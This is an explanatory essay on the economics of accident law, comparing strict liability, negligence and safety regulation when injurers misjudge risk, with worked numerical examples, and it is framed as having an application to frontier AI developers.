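# Overoptimistic injurers and the choice between liability and safety regulation, with an application to frontier AI developers

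## The accident model and where a mistaken belief about risk enters it

The economic analysis of accident law studies how legal rules change the behaviour of people and firms whose activities can harm others. Economists in this field treat a lawsuit mainly as an incentive, because a firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Since the 1970s they have used mathematical models to compare liability, under which victims sue after an accident, with safety regulation, under which the state requires precautions beforehand. Most of these models assume that whoever creates a risk knows how large it is, but a smaller body of work covers the case where that party is too optimistic. This case matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they make many of the estimates of how dangerous those models are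 and have no long accident record to check those estimates against.

### Care, activity and the two liability rules

The simplest version of the model has an *injurer*, whose activity may cause an accident, and a *victim*, who suffers the loss. Only the injurer can do anything to prevent it. Two cases that come close, from Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, are a plane that crashes into a house and a water main that breaks and floods a basement. (Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the standard theory.)

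Write x for *care*, meaning what the injurer spends on precaution. Let p(x) be the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if one happens. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, takes society's aim to be the lowest possible total of care costs and expected harm:

x + p(x)h

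Call the level of care that achieves this x*. At x*, one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar, or in symbols 1 = −p′(x*)h. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives a small example in which an accident causes a loss of 100:

| Care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
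| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care is the social optimum in this model. High care would prevent more accidents, but it costs another 3 and reduces expected harm by only another 2. Moderate care still leaves a 10% chance of an accident, so an accident doesn't prove that anyone took too little care.

With no liability at all, the injurer takes no care, since care costs money and the benefit goes to somebody else. Two legal rules change this. Under *strict liability* the injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Its own expected costs are then x + p(x)h, the same sum that society wants to minimise, so it chooses moderate care. (The model assumes a risk-neutral injurer, for whom a 10% chance of losing $100,000 is as bad as a certain loss of $10,000.)

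Under *negligence*, the injurer pays only if its care fell below *due care*, the standard the court sets. Suppose the court sets due care at the moderate level. An injurer that takes moderate care spends 3 and owes nothing. One that takes no care faces expected damages of 15, and one that takes high care spends 6 and gets no further protection from suit. Moderate care is again the least expensive choice. Shavell credits Brown's 1973 work with proving that both rules produce optimal care. Negligence requires more information, however, because the court must determine x* and how much care the injurer took as well as the harm, which is all it needs to measure under strict liability.

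The two rules can lead to different *activity levels*, meaning how much of the risky activity the injurer undertakes, as distinct from how carefully. Suppose each run of the activity carries the costs in the table, and the injurer values one more run at 8. With moderate care, the run costs society 13, so it shouldn't happen. Under strict liability, the injurer would bear the whole 13 and so doesn't go ahead. Under negligence, the injurer spends 3 on care, owes nothing if an accident follows, and goes ahead for a gain of 5. Shavell gives the example of motorists who drive with due care and therefore never pay for the pedestrians they hit. They will go out for a drive on a whim because they don't pay for the extra risk to pedestrians.

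Let b(z) be the injurer's benefit from running the activity z times. A strictly liable injurer keeps going until the benefit of one more run, b′(z), falls to x* + p(x*)h, while an injurer under negligence keeps going until it falls to x*. The gap, p(x*)h, is the expected harm that remains after due care, so negligence does worst with activities that stay dangerous even with due care. Courts could in principle include the amount of activity in the negligence standard, but they would have to decide how much driving, say, is right and find out how much the defendant had done. Negligence also gives the injurer no reason to take precautions that a court can't observe, such as checking the mirror often, while strict liability does.

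### Shavell's four grounds for choosing between liability and regulation

If strict liability gets both care and activity right, a state needs some other reason to use an *ex ante rule*, a requirement that applies before any harm occurs, such as a mandated precaution or a licence. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identified four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Its technical companion, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), supplies the examples.

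Take ability to pay. A hotel fire or the collapse of a dam can cost more than the responsible firm owns. A firm with assets of y can lose at most y, and harm beyond that point gives it no further reason for care. The threat of suit can also be weak. A lung cancer might come from the patient's workplace, from medical X-rays or from nothing in particular, and it may appear decades after the exposure. Or the harm may be so widely spread that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. If q is the probability that an injurer who causes harm faces suit, the injurer minimises

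x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

and takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or y is below h. A regulator who requires the precaution directly avoids both problems.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because a regulator has to inspect firms whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts hear cases only after harm has occurred. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, shows that this holds even for negligence, where the court examines the same kind of conduct as an inspector would. The saving is largest where accidents are rare. It can disappear where compliance is easy to check, as with the height of a factory chimney, or where one polluter harms millions of people who would all have to prove their losses.

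The last factor, knowledge, can favour either liability or regulation. A tree's owner knows roughly how likely it is to fall on the neighbour's garage, and a regulatory agency doesn't, so it makes sense to let the owner decide what precautions to take under the threat of a lawsuit. But assessing many health and environmental risks well takes medical or ecological expertise that an agency may have and a firm may lack.

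All of this reasoning assumes that better information guarantees better judgment. In the basic version of Shavell's 1983 model, the parties know perfectly the risks they create, and liability has an informational advantage because these same parties decide how much care to take. But a firm can have all the relevant information and still interpret it too optimistically, and an outsider with half that information might estimate the risk more accurately.

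In an extension of his 1983 model, Shavell lets injurers underestimate risk. The harm has two parts, one that only the injurer knows and one that only the regulator knows, and the injurer uses the average value for the part it doesn't know. In the numerical version, that part is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, so the injurer plans for $10,000. When the true value is $20,000, the injurer takes too little care, and if the shortfall is large enough, regulation works better than liability. When the true value is $0, it takes too much care. The injurer's estimate is right on average, and it errs only because it lacks a fact. Shavell has to assume that the regulator can't simply pass that fact on, perhaps because it is too technical. An optimistic injurer, by contrast, might know the same three possibilities and their odds but plan for $5,000 every time.

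Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler (1998), in *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics*, made this kind of error a subject for legal economists. They compared it with imperfect information, which also has predictable effects on behaviour, but distinguished the two because people's judgments depart systematically from unbiased forecasts. One of their examples is the *availability heuristic*, judging how common something is by how easily instances come to mind. People who have recently seen a car accident think accidents more likely than people who haven't. A firm that has never had a disaster may likewise find disasters hard to imagine, but whether firms underestimate their risks is an empirical question.

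Early accident theory included people who misjudge risk, but usually as victims. Shavell's 1980 article considers restaurant customers who underestimate the chance of food poisoning. Under negligence, they buy too many meals because a careful restaurant owes them nothing and they underestimate the losses they will bear. Under strict liability, the restaurant pays for the losses and includes them in the price, so customers buy the right number of meals whatever they believe. Shavell adds that this works only for harms that money can fully compensate. Strict liability helps here because it moves the loss from the party who misjudges the risk to the party who doesn't. When the injurer is the one who misjudges the risk, strict liability does the reverse and puts the loss on the party who misjudges it.

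### The argument from optimism

Suppose, then, that the injurer perceives only a fraction λ of the true accident probability, the same fraction at every level of care. Call λ the *perceived share*: 1 is accurate and anything below 1 is optimistic. An injurer who believes that an accident is less likely than it is will be called *risk-optimistic*. Under strict liability, a risk-optimistic injurer of this proportional kind minimises

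x + λp(x)h

which is just what an accurate injurer would do if the harm were only λh.

In the table above, an injurer with λ = 0.5 expects total costs of 7.5, 8 and 10 at the three levels of care. It therefore takes no care, and the true social cost is 15 instead of the 13 it would be with moderate care. The injurer switches from no care to moderate care at λ = 0.6. An injurer with λ = 0.7 still chooses moderate care, but only because care in this example comes in big steps. If care can vary continuously, any λ below 1 reduces it at least slightly below x*.

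From here there is a short route to the conclusion that regulation should replace or supplement liability:

1. Injurers underestimate the probability of an accident.
2. Under liability, an injurer's own estimate determines how much care it takes.
3. So injurers take too little care under liability.
4. An ex ante rule does not depend on the injurer's estimate.
5. The rule-maker's own estimate of the risk is good enough.

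Therefore an ex ante rule does better than liability.

The sections that follow test each premise. None of them is obviously false, and none of them is safe.

Premise 1 is a claim about psychology and organisations, and it needs evidence about firms rather than people in general. Premise 2 describes strict liability well but negligence less well, because under negligence the court's estimate of the risk sets the standard of care and the injurer only has to decide whether to meet it.

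Premise 3 follows from the proportional kind of risk optimism, but not from optimism in general. How much care an injurer takes depends on how much it believes extra care would reduce the risk, and it can be optimistic about that too. A *precaution-optimistic* injurer believes that extra care lowers the accident probability more than it really does. Suppose an injurer in Shavell's example accepts the true probabilities of 15% with no care and 10% with moderate care, but thinks that high care would bring the probability down to 5%. It expects high care to cost 6 + 5 = 11 in total, prefers that to the 13 for moderate care, and takes more care than it should.

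Premise 4 is true of the precaution that the rule covers, provided that somebody enforces the rule. It does not address how much of the activity the injurer does. If a regulator makes the injurer with λ = 0.5 take moderate care, and strict liability continues to apply, the injurer thinks that each run of its activity costs it 3 + 5 = 8. The true cost is 13, so the injurer takes the right care but still does too much of the activity. Shavell notes that regulators mostly control precautions and not the amount of activity, so an ordinary safety rule would not correct this excess.

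Then there is the rule-maker. Jolls and colleagues remind their readers that government officials are "behavioral actors too", as open to error as the people they regulate. A regulator also needs to know more than a court under strict liability, since it has to estimate what precautions cost and how well they work before it can say which ones are worth requiring. How good is "good enough"? In the example, suppose the regulator gets it wrong and requires high care. The total cost is 14. That still beats the 15 that results when an injurer with λ = 0.5 takes no care under strict liability. It is worse than the 13 that results when λ is 0.7. So premise 5 can't stand alone: how much error one can tolerate in the regulator depends on how large the injurer's error is. (Shavell also studies using regulation and liability together, which is often better than either, and the argument is stronger if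 its conclusion allows for that.)

### One skipped test, five explanations

Premise 1 is also hard to establish from firms' behavior, because other things lead to the same behavior. Imagine a firm that can run a safety test on a new product for $3 million. The test would cut the chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm from 15% to 10%. That reduces expected harm by $5 million, so the test is worth running. Each of the five firms below would still skip it, and all but the second are under strict liability. The figures are illustrative.

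| Why the firm skips the test | Its estimate of the risk without and with the test | What it expects to pay per accident | What it thinks the test would save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism (λ = 0.5) | 7.5% and 5% | $100 million | $2.5 million |
| It does not bear the harm | 15% and 10% | nothing | nothing |
| It is judgment-proof, with assets of $50 million | 15% and 10% | $50 million | $2.5 million |
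| It conceals a known risk and expects to get away with it half the time | 15% and 10% | $50 million on average | $2.5 million |
| It reasonably disagrees about what the test achieves | 15% and 12.5% | $100 million | $2.5 million |

In every row the saving is less than the $3 million price of the test, and an observer who sees only the decision can't tell which firm made it.

A firm does not bear the harm it causes if no liability rule applies to it or if its victims have no practical way to sue. Such a firm makes no mistake and responds sensibly to its situation. A *judgment-proof* firm cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, stresses that firms as well as individuals can be in this position. A judgment-proof firm also sees the risk accurately, but it has less to lose than its victims do.

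Unlike the other two, the concealing firm works to keep the victims from finding out. It may have a further reason to skip the test, since a bad result would leave a document for the victims' lawyers to find. To outsiders it can look much like an optimist, because it says in public what the optimist sincerely believes.

Reasonable disagreement is the hardest to separate from optimism, because in both cases the firm differs from the regulator over the same kind of quantity and may turn out to be wrong. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient Liability Law When Parties Genuinely Disagree*, models an injurer and a victim who hold different beliefs about the probability of harm at a given level of precaution. Franzoni allows only beliefs that are compatible with the available evidence, and attributes such disagreements to confounding factors and long causal chains. If the evidence in the example supports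 any figure between one and seven percentage points for what the test achieves, a firm that settles on 2.5 is not being irrational, even if the true figure is five. An optimist goes below what its evidence supports, or picks the low end of the range every time. A single decision will rarely show whether a firm is optimistic, but a long run of decisions might, since honest disagreement about poor evidence should produce some estimates that are too high.

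The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a court doubles the damages, the optimist now thinks the test would save it $5 million, and runs it. The judgment-proof firm doesn't change its mind, because it was already going to lose everything it had. Neither does the firm that never pays damages, because it wouldn't pay the larger amount either. The concealing firm has more reason to run the test, but also more reason to hide what it knows. The firm that reasonably disagrees will run the test, but the parties disagree about whether that is an improvement.

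A rule requiring the test would make all five firms run it, if the regulator enforces the rule. A regulator may therefore have good reason to impose it without knowing why firms skip the test. But if they skip it because they have too few assets to pay damages or are unlikely to be sued, the case for the rule is the one Shavell made in 1984, and optimism adds nothing to it. The causes can also combine. A firm that perceives half the risk and owns half of what it might have to pay will think that the test saves it $1.25 million, and a court that corrects only one of these problems will leave the other in place.

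Better evidence would be records of what the firm privately believed and what data it had at the time. An internal memo that puts the accident probability at 15% rules out risk optimism, at least for its writer and whoever acted on it. A memo that puts it at 7.5% would come much closer to supporting premise 1 if the writers' own data pointed to 15% and they had no reason to expect outsiders to read it.

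## How different kinds of optimism change care under strict liability

Premise 3 of the argument from optimism is that injurers who underestimate the probability of an accident take too little care under liability. Whether that is true depends on what exactly they get wrong. Write p̂(x) for the accident probability that an injurer perceives at care level x. Under strict liability it minimises

x + p̂(x)h

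and goes on adding care until the condition for optimal care seems to hold, that is, until 1 = −p̂′(x)h. This condition contains the slope p̂′(x), meaning how much the injurer thinks a little more care would lower the probability. It doesn't contain the level p̂(x). So an injurer might believe that accidents are far rarer than they are and still take the right care, as long as it is right about the difference that extra care makes.

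The injurers in this section can all pay for the harm they cause, and their victims always sue, so any error in their level of care comes from misjudging the risk. The numbers are illustrative unless they are attributed to a named author.

### Perceiving a fixed fraction of the risk

As before, a proportional optimist perceives the accident probability as λp(x). Suppose that p(x) = 1/(1 + x) and h = 100. An accident is then certain without care, 50% likely at a care level of 1, and 10% likely at a care level of 9. The socially optimal care level is 9, where care costs 9 and expected harm is 10, for a total cost of 19.

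The optimist minimises x + 100λ/(1 + x). Its perceived saving from one more dollar of care is 100λ/(1 + x)², and setting that equal to 1 gives

x = 10√λ − 1

| Perceived share λ | Care | Probability the injurer perceives | True probability | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 10% | 19 |
| 0.64 | 7 | 8% | 12.5% | 19.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5% | 20% | 24 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 2% | 50% | 51 |

If λ is 0.01 or less, the injurer takes no care and the social cost is 100. The square root is specific to this p(x), but whenever care has diminishing returns, lowering λ either reduces care or leaves it unchanged.

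Premise 3 is true of this kind of optimism, but the damage varies a lot with how optimistic the injurer is. An injurer that misses 36% of the risk (λ = 0.64) adds only 0.5 to a social cost of 19, because the care it skips would have cost 2 and reduced expected harm by 2.5. The injurer with λ = 0.25 saves 5 and adds 10 in expected harm. With λ = 0.04, it saves 8 and adds 40. To show that liability is failing badly, one would therefore need to know roughly how optimistic injurers are, and not only that they are somewhat optimistic.

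An optimist with λ = 0.25 spends less than half as much on care as an accurate injurer, but it doesn't feel reckless. It believes it has reduced the probability of an accident to 5%, which is lower than the 10% that the accurate injurer knowingly accepts.

Legal economists who write about optimism usually mean roughly that an optimist sees each additional precaution as worth less than it really is. Parisi and Luppi make this assumption in *Más allá de la Responsabilidad* ("Beyond Liability"). In their example, a driver thinks he can speed through an intersection without hitting a pedestrian, and the pedestrian thinks she can get across before the car arrives. If the driver perceives a tenth of the true chance of a collision at every speed, slowing down seems to him a tenth as valuable as it is.

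Parisi and Luppi add that the result would be much the same if the optimist underestimated the size of the loss instead of its probability. But an injurer may have no firm estimate of the loss. Mondello's *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories* models injurers who have to form beliefs about the cost of a major accident without knowing the odds. When the court and the regulator agree, care in that model still never reaches the social optimum under strict liability or negligence.

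Injurers that have never thought of the danger are at the far end of the scale. *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2024) studies parties who start out unaware that an act can cause harm and find out later. In the notation used here, their λ is zero, and they have no reason to spend anything on preventing that harm until they find out.

### Underestimating the risk by a constant amount

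Now suppose that the injurer perceives p(x) − k, where k is the same at every level of care. The perceived curve is parallel to the true one but lower. Eric Posner pointed out in *Probability Errors* (2003) that this injurer takes optimal care.

Such an error could arise if the injurer overlooks a cause of accidents that its own precautions can't affect. For example, the operator of a chemical plant might forget that a plane could crash into its storage tank. Inspecting the valves more often doesn't reduce that risk, so the operator underestimates the total risk but still correctly estimates how much the inspections reduce it.

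In the example with p(x) = 1/(1 + x) and h = 100, let k be 5 percentage points. Raising care from 8 to 9 lowers the true probability from 11.1% to 10%, while the optimist thinks it falls from 6.1% to 5%. Either way, the extra dollar saves about $1.11, so both injurers spend it. The next dollar would save only about 91 cents, so both stop at 9. The optimist believes its total cost is $14 when it is really $19. This error affects how much of the activity it undertakes, but not how carefully it does so.

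This exception to premise 3 is limited because a probability can't fall below zero. A parallel shift leaves care unchanged only if k is no larger than the true accident probability at the optimal level of care, which is 10% in this example. If k is 20 percentage points, the injurer thinks that a care level of 4 removes the risk entirely, so it stops there, with a true accident probability of 20%. The proportional optimist with λ = 0.25 takes the same level of care. The rarer accidents are under optimal care, the smaller the error needed to reduce care. If optimal care would bring the probability down to one in ten thousand, an injurer that underestimates the probability by a constant two in ten thousand takes too little care.

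### Treating small probabilities as zero

An injurer might also estimate large risks correctly but dismiss small ones. For example, a firm might work on a hazard until its engineers call the remaining risk negligible, and then stop thinking about it. Posner models this with a threshold t. The injurer perceives the true probability when it is t or higher, and zero when it is lower.

For example, suppose p(x) = 1/x² and h = 4, with a minimum care level of 1, where an accident is certain. The social cost, x + 4/x², is lowest at a care level of 2, where the accident probability is one in four and the total is 2 + 1 = 3.

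The injurer with a threshold has two options. It can treat the risk as real and choose the best level of care for it, which is 2, at an expected cost of 3. Or it can take just enough care to push the probability below t, after which it believes it has nothing left to pay. This requires a care level of 1/√t, which the injurer believes is also its total cost. It picks whichever option seems cheaper.

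| Ignores probabilities below | Care needed to get there | Care it chooses | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/8 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 3.33 |
| 1/2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 3.41 |

Call the care needed to reach the threshold x_t. There are three regions, and they exist for any p(x) of the usual shape:

- If x_t is greater than x* + p(x*)h, getting below the threshold costs more than living with the risk. The injurer takes the right care. In the example this happens when t is below 1/9.
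- If x_t lies between x* and x* + p(x*)h, the injurer takes too much care. In the example t is between 1/9 and 1/4.
- If x_t is less than x*, it takes too little care. In the example t is above 1/4.

In the middle region, an injurer that ignores probabilities below 1/8 surprisingly takes 41% more care than it should, even though it never overestimates a risk at any level of care. Just before the threshold, it sees an expected harm of 0.5. The last cent of care brings the probability below 1/8 and so seems to eliminate that harm, but actually barely reduces it. Premise 3 is therefore false for this injurer, and a regulator that responded to its optimism by demanding more care would make matters worse.

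The effect of optimism also depends on the size of the harm, h, and on which of two versions of the threshold applies. A *harm-insensitive* injurer ignores the same probabilities however large the harm. With a threshold of 1/8, it takes the right care when h is below about 3.4, too much when h is between 3.4 and 11.3, and too little when h is larger. At h = 500, optimal care is 10 and the lowest possible social cost is 15. The injurer still takes care of only 2.83, because the accident probability drops below 1/8 at that point, and the social cost is about 65.

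A *harm-sensitive* injurer pays attention to smaller probabilities when the harm would be larger. In a simple model, it ignores an accident once the expected harm, p(x)h, falls below 0.5. With h = 4, it behaves exactly like the harm-insensitive injurer and chooses a care level of 2.83. With h = 500, it ignores the accident only if the probability is below one in a thousand, which would require a care level of 31.6. It instead treats the risk as real and chooses the right care level of 10, which costs it only 15 in care and expected liability.

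The two versions thus behave identically at h = 4 but very differently for catastrophes. There is some evidence that ordinary people are harm-sensitive. *Accident Liability with Rank Dependence* (Eide 2007) cites a 1989 review of surveys by the British Health and Safety Executive, which concluded that the public worries about even a small possibility of mass casualties but hardly at all about the average number of accidents per year. But this evidence is about potential victims, and a firm that manages many routine hazards might well apply one cut-off to all of them.

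### Distrusting one's own estimate

The injurers discussed so far are confident in their probability estimates, but an injurer with little experience of a risk may not be. Joshua Teitelbaum's *A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity* (2007) adds this lack of confidence, called *ambiguity*, to the accident model.

In Teitelbaum's model the injurer doesn't multiply the harm by p(x). It uses a decision weight,

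δα + (1 − δ)p(x)

The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures ambiguity. At δ = 0 the injurer fully trusts its estimate of the probability of an accident, and at δ = 1 it ignores the estimate. The number α, also between 0 and 1, measures pessimism, which determines what the injurer assumes to the extent that it doesn't rely on the estimate. A complete optimist (α = 0) assumes that no accident will happen, and a complete pessimist (α = 1) assumes that one will.

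With a fixed loss of 25 and p(x) = 1/(1 + x) again, the injurer minimises x + 25[δα + (1 − δ)/(1 + x)]. This gives x = 5√(1 − δ) − 1, so care does not depend on α.

| Ambiguity δ | Care | True probability | Complete optimist's weight | Complete pessimist's weight | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 9 |
| 0.36 | 3 | 25% | 16% | 52% | 9.25 |
| 0.84 | 1 | 50% | 8% | 92% | 13.5 |

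The optimist and the pessimist take the same care in every row, and both take less as ambiguity rises. In the last row, the pessimist acts as if an accident were 92% likely but takes a quarter of the care it should.

This is because precautions don't change δα, the part of the weight that represents the pessimist's dread of an accident. Care reduces only the other part, (1 − δ)p(x), which is smaller the less the injurer trusts its estimate. Similarly, a driver who feels that crashes are a matter of fate has little reason to slow down. The complete optimist's weight is (1 − δ)p(x), so this case is equivalent to the proportional optimist with λ = 1 − δ.

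This depends on the loss being fixed. Many precautions, such as sprinkler systems, limit the damage without preventing the accident. Suppose that a fire has a probability of 25% whatever the owner does, and that care of x reduces the loss to 100/(1 + x). An owner who trusts the 25% takes care of 4. With δ = 0.36, a complete optimist gives the fire a weight of 16% and takes care of 3, while a complete pessimist gives it a weight of 52% and takes care of about 6.2. The pessimist now takes more care because reducing the loss is worth more to someone who expects to suffer it.

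Most real precautions do some of both. If the loss is h(x), a little more ambiguity raises care when

(α − p(x)) · |h′(x)| > |p′(x)| · h(x)

The left side is the extra value that the injurer puts on shrinking the loss, and the right side is the confidence it loses in preventing the accident. For an optimist, meaning an injurer whose α is below the true probability, the left side is negative, so ambiguity always lowers care. For a pessimist, the effect depends on how much the precaution reduces the loss and how much it reduces the chance of an accident. Teitelbaum finds that ambiguity usually lowers the care of optimists and raises the care of pessimists, but it does not raise the care of pessimists when the loss is fixed.

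Teitelbaum's δ also doesn't vary with the injurer's level of care. That may be wrong for precautions like testing, which can make a product both safer and better understood. *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity* (Franzoni, 2015) uses a different model, in which parties dislike ambiguity much as they dislike ordinary risk. If greater care also reduces ambiguity, the two dislikes tend to have similar effects on which liability rule is best.

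Letting δ fall with care in Teitelbaum's formula shows why this matters. A pessimist then has a second reason to run the test, because resolving the uncertainty could remove the extra weight it gives the accident. An optimist has a reason not to run the test, because under uncertainty it gives the accident less weight than its own estimate implies, and resolving the uncertainty would remove that reduction.

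### Distorting a known probability

Psychologists have found that people who know a probability exactly may still act as if it were different. In *prospect theory*, the account of choice under risk that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Accidents are mostly improbable, so this weighting might make injurers too careful, but two economists who built it into the accident model disagreed about whether it does.

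Eide lets the injurer replace p(x) with q(p(x)), where q is a *weighting function* that turns true probabilities into the weights the injurer uses. The injurer then adds care until

1 = −q′(p(x)) · p′(x) · h

The term q′ is the slope of the weighting function. An injurer takes too much care if the slope is above 1 at the level of care they choose, and too little if it is below 1. Since people tend to overweight small probabilities of bad outcomes, Eide concludes that strict liability will tend to produce too much care.

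Bigus (2007), in *Wie sollte das Deliktsrecht bei beschränkt rationalem Verhalten des Schädigers ausgestaltet sein?* ("How should tort law be designed when injurers are boundedly rational?"), starts from the same psychology and gets the opposite result. The injurer is an auditor checking a company's accounts, which contain an error. If the auditor misses the error, investors lose €1 million. Each hour of work costs the auditor €200. These are four of the seven levels of care in the example:

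| Hours | Cost of the work | True chance of missing the error | Weight the auditor gives it | Total cost as the auditor sees it | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | €80,000 | 12% | 12.7% | €207,000 | €200,000 |
| 500 | €100,000 | 9% | 10.4% | €204,000 | €190,000 |
| 600 | €120,000 | 6.5% | 8.5% | €205,000 | €185,000 |
| 700 | €140,000 | 5% | 7.5% | €215,000 | €190,000 |

The auditor overestimates the risk in every row but still works only 500 hours, when 600 would be best. The extra 100 hours cost €20,000. They lower the true probability by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth €25,000, but they lower the weight the auditor gives it by only 1.9 points, which seems to the auditor to be worth €19,000. Bigus reports that the shortfall remains under other weighting functions.

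Looking at where the weighting function is steep reconciles the two papers. Eide treats overweighting a probability as the same thing as having a slope above 1, but a function can overweight a probability where its slope is below 1. In a widely used formula by the economist Drazen Prelec, q(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65), a probability of 1% gets a weight of about 6.7%, and the slope there is about 2.6. A probability of 20% gets a weight of 25.6%, but the slope is only 0.7. The slope passes through 1 at a probability of about 7%, while the weights stay above the true probabilities until about 37%. So between 7% and 37%, an injurer with these weights thinks the risk is larger than it is and undervalues any reduction in it. Below 7%, the injurer overvalues reductions, as Eide expects.

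Bigus's auditor faces probabilities below 7% and still undervalues reductions, because Bigus uses Kahneman and Tversky's original weighting function, in which the weight jumps as soon as a probability rises above zero. Most of the overweighting is in this jump, and above it the weight changes too little when the probability changes. The auditor would place a high value on reducing the probability to zero, but under strict liability it can't, because some chance of missing the error always remains.

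The shape of the curve at very low probabilities therefore determines which of them is right about a given accident. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, many of them with students, and it doesn't settle what shape the curve has for firms. Bigus expects firms to distort probabilities less than individuals do, and expects the distortion to last longest where accidents are too rare to learn from.

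Prospect theory also includes *loss aversion*, which can instead raise care. People generally feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. If the auditor knows the true probabilities but weighs damages at two and a half times their amount, it works 800 hours instead of the right 600. If it also counts its own working costs as losses, it weighs costs and damages up by the same factor and works 600 hours. Bigus knew of no study that showed which assumption is more realistic.

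Bigus also treats loss aversion and probability weighting separately, but one can combine them in his example. An auditor that uses the distorted weights and counts only damages as losses is indifferent between 700 and 800 hours. It takes too much care, even though it gives too little weight to how much each extra hour reduces the risk.

Eide also asks how to decide what level of care is right. If people overweight small probabilities because they don't know the true ones, a court or regulator has good reason to use the true ones. But if people know the true probabilities and want more protection against disasters than expected harm alone would justify, society's aim might have to include their weights too. If the injurer and the victim weight probabilities in the same way, strict liability then produces exactly the care this aim calls for, even if that care looks excessive when judged by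 expected harm alone.

### Optimism about risk and optimism about precautions

The terms risk-optimistic and precaution-optimistic come from Franzoni, who measures both kinds of optimism against the victim's beliefs instead of the true probabilities. In his model too, the injurer's care under strict liability depends only on the slope of its beliefs.

The proportional optimist is optimistic about the risk but pessimistic about precautions, and it takes too little care because of that pessimism. If it thinks the risk is a quarter of its true size, it also thinks any precaution removes only a quarter as much risk as it really does. Teitelbaum's pessimist with a fixed loss and Bigus's auditor are also pessimistic about precautions, so they take too little care even though they overestimate the risk.

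Overconfidence in one's own skill is harder to classify. Parisi and Luppi define optimism as both overestimating one's abilities and underestimating the risk, and they describe optimists who believe they can reduce the probability of an accident to zero with a little care. That sounds like optimism about precautions, which might seem likely to increase care.

Suppose the true probability is still 1/(1 + x), but the injurer believes it is 1/(1 + x)². At a care level of 1, it thinks the probability is 25% when it is 50%, and at a care level of 4, it thinks the probability is 4% when it is 20%. Up to a care level of 1, the injurer overestimates how much each extra bit of care reduces the risk. Beyond that, it underestimates the reduction because it thinks there is hardly any risk left to remove. The same optimism therefore leads it to take slightly too much care when the harm is small (0.59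 instead of 0.41 for a harm of 2) and far too little when the harm is large (4.8 instead of 9 for a harm of 100). In the second case, the social cost rises from 19 to about 22.

If enough care would remove all the risk, and the injurer knows this, then the perceived and true probabilities of harm both fall to zero as care increases. An injurer that thinks the first precautions remove most of the risk must therefore think that later ones remove little. It can't, at every level of care, both underestimate the risk and overestimate how much further precautions would reduce it.

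An optimistic injurer can take too much care if some of the risk is unavoidable and it doesn't realise this. Suppose that the true probability of an accident is 0.4 + 0.36/(1 + x), so that four runs in ten go wrong however careful the injurer is. An injurer that blames every accident on carelessness might believe that the probability is 0.64/(1 + x), which underestimates the risk at every level of care. With h = 100, the right level of care is 5, but the injurer chooses 7 because it thinks its precautions prevent accidents that are in fact unavoidable. This is a counterexample to premise 3 that doesn't involve a threshold. The extra care raises the social cost only slightly, from 51 to 51.5, but the injurer thinks that its total cost is 15.

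Premise 3 therefore has to be narrowed. Under strict liability, injurers take too little care if they undervalue the next precaution. People who underestimate a risk often undervalue precautions too, but not always, so evidence that managers think accidents are rarer than they are can't establish the premise on its own. A researcher would have to ask managers how likely an accident is now and how likely it would be if they added a particular precaution, then compare the difference with the precaution's actual effect.

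## Negligence and whose estimate of risk counts

Premise 2 of the argument from optimism, that an injurer's own estimate of risk determines how much care it takes, is weaker under negligence because the court sets the standard of care. The injurer's estimate determines only whether it prefers to meet that standard or to fall short and pay for any accident.

Negligence leaves more room for error in a firm's estimate of risk than strict liability does. Suppose a $3 million safety test cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 15% to 10%. Under strict liability, a proportional optimist, who perceives only a fraction λ of the true risk, thinks the test saves it λ × $5 million, so it runs the test only if λ is at least 0.6. Under negligence, if due care includes the test, a firm that runs it owes nothing even if the accident happens, while a firm that skips it is liable for the whole 15%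 risk. Running the test therefore seems to save the optimist λ × $15 million, and it runs the test if λ is at least 0.2. An optimist with λ = 0.5 would skip the test under strict liability and run it under negligence.

### When a proportional optimist complies

The same comparison works when care varies continuously. Let p(x) = 1/(1 + x) again, and suppose the court sets due care at the social optimum, √h − 1. An injurer that complies pays that amount and nothing more. One that falls short is liable for whatever happens, so it chooses the care it would choose under strict liability, √(λh) − 1, and expects a total cost of 2√(λh) − 1. It complies if

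√h − 1 ≤ 2√(λh) − 1

The harm cancels out, which leaves λ ≥ 1/4. An injurer that perceives at least a quarter of the true risk takes full due care, whatever the harm. (If h is below 4, it complies at slightly lower values of λ too.) With h = 100:

| Perceived share λ | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence | Social cost under strict liability | Social cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
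| 1 | 9 | 9 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.64 | 7 | 9 | 19.5 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 9 | 24 | 19 |
| 0.24 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 51 | 51 |

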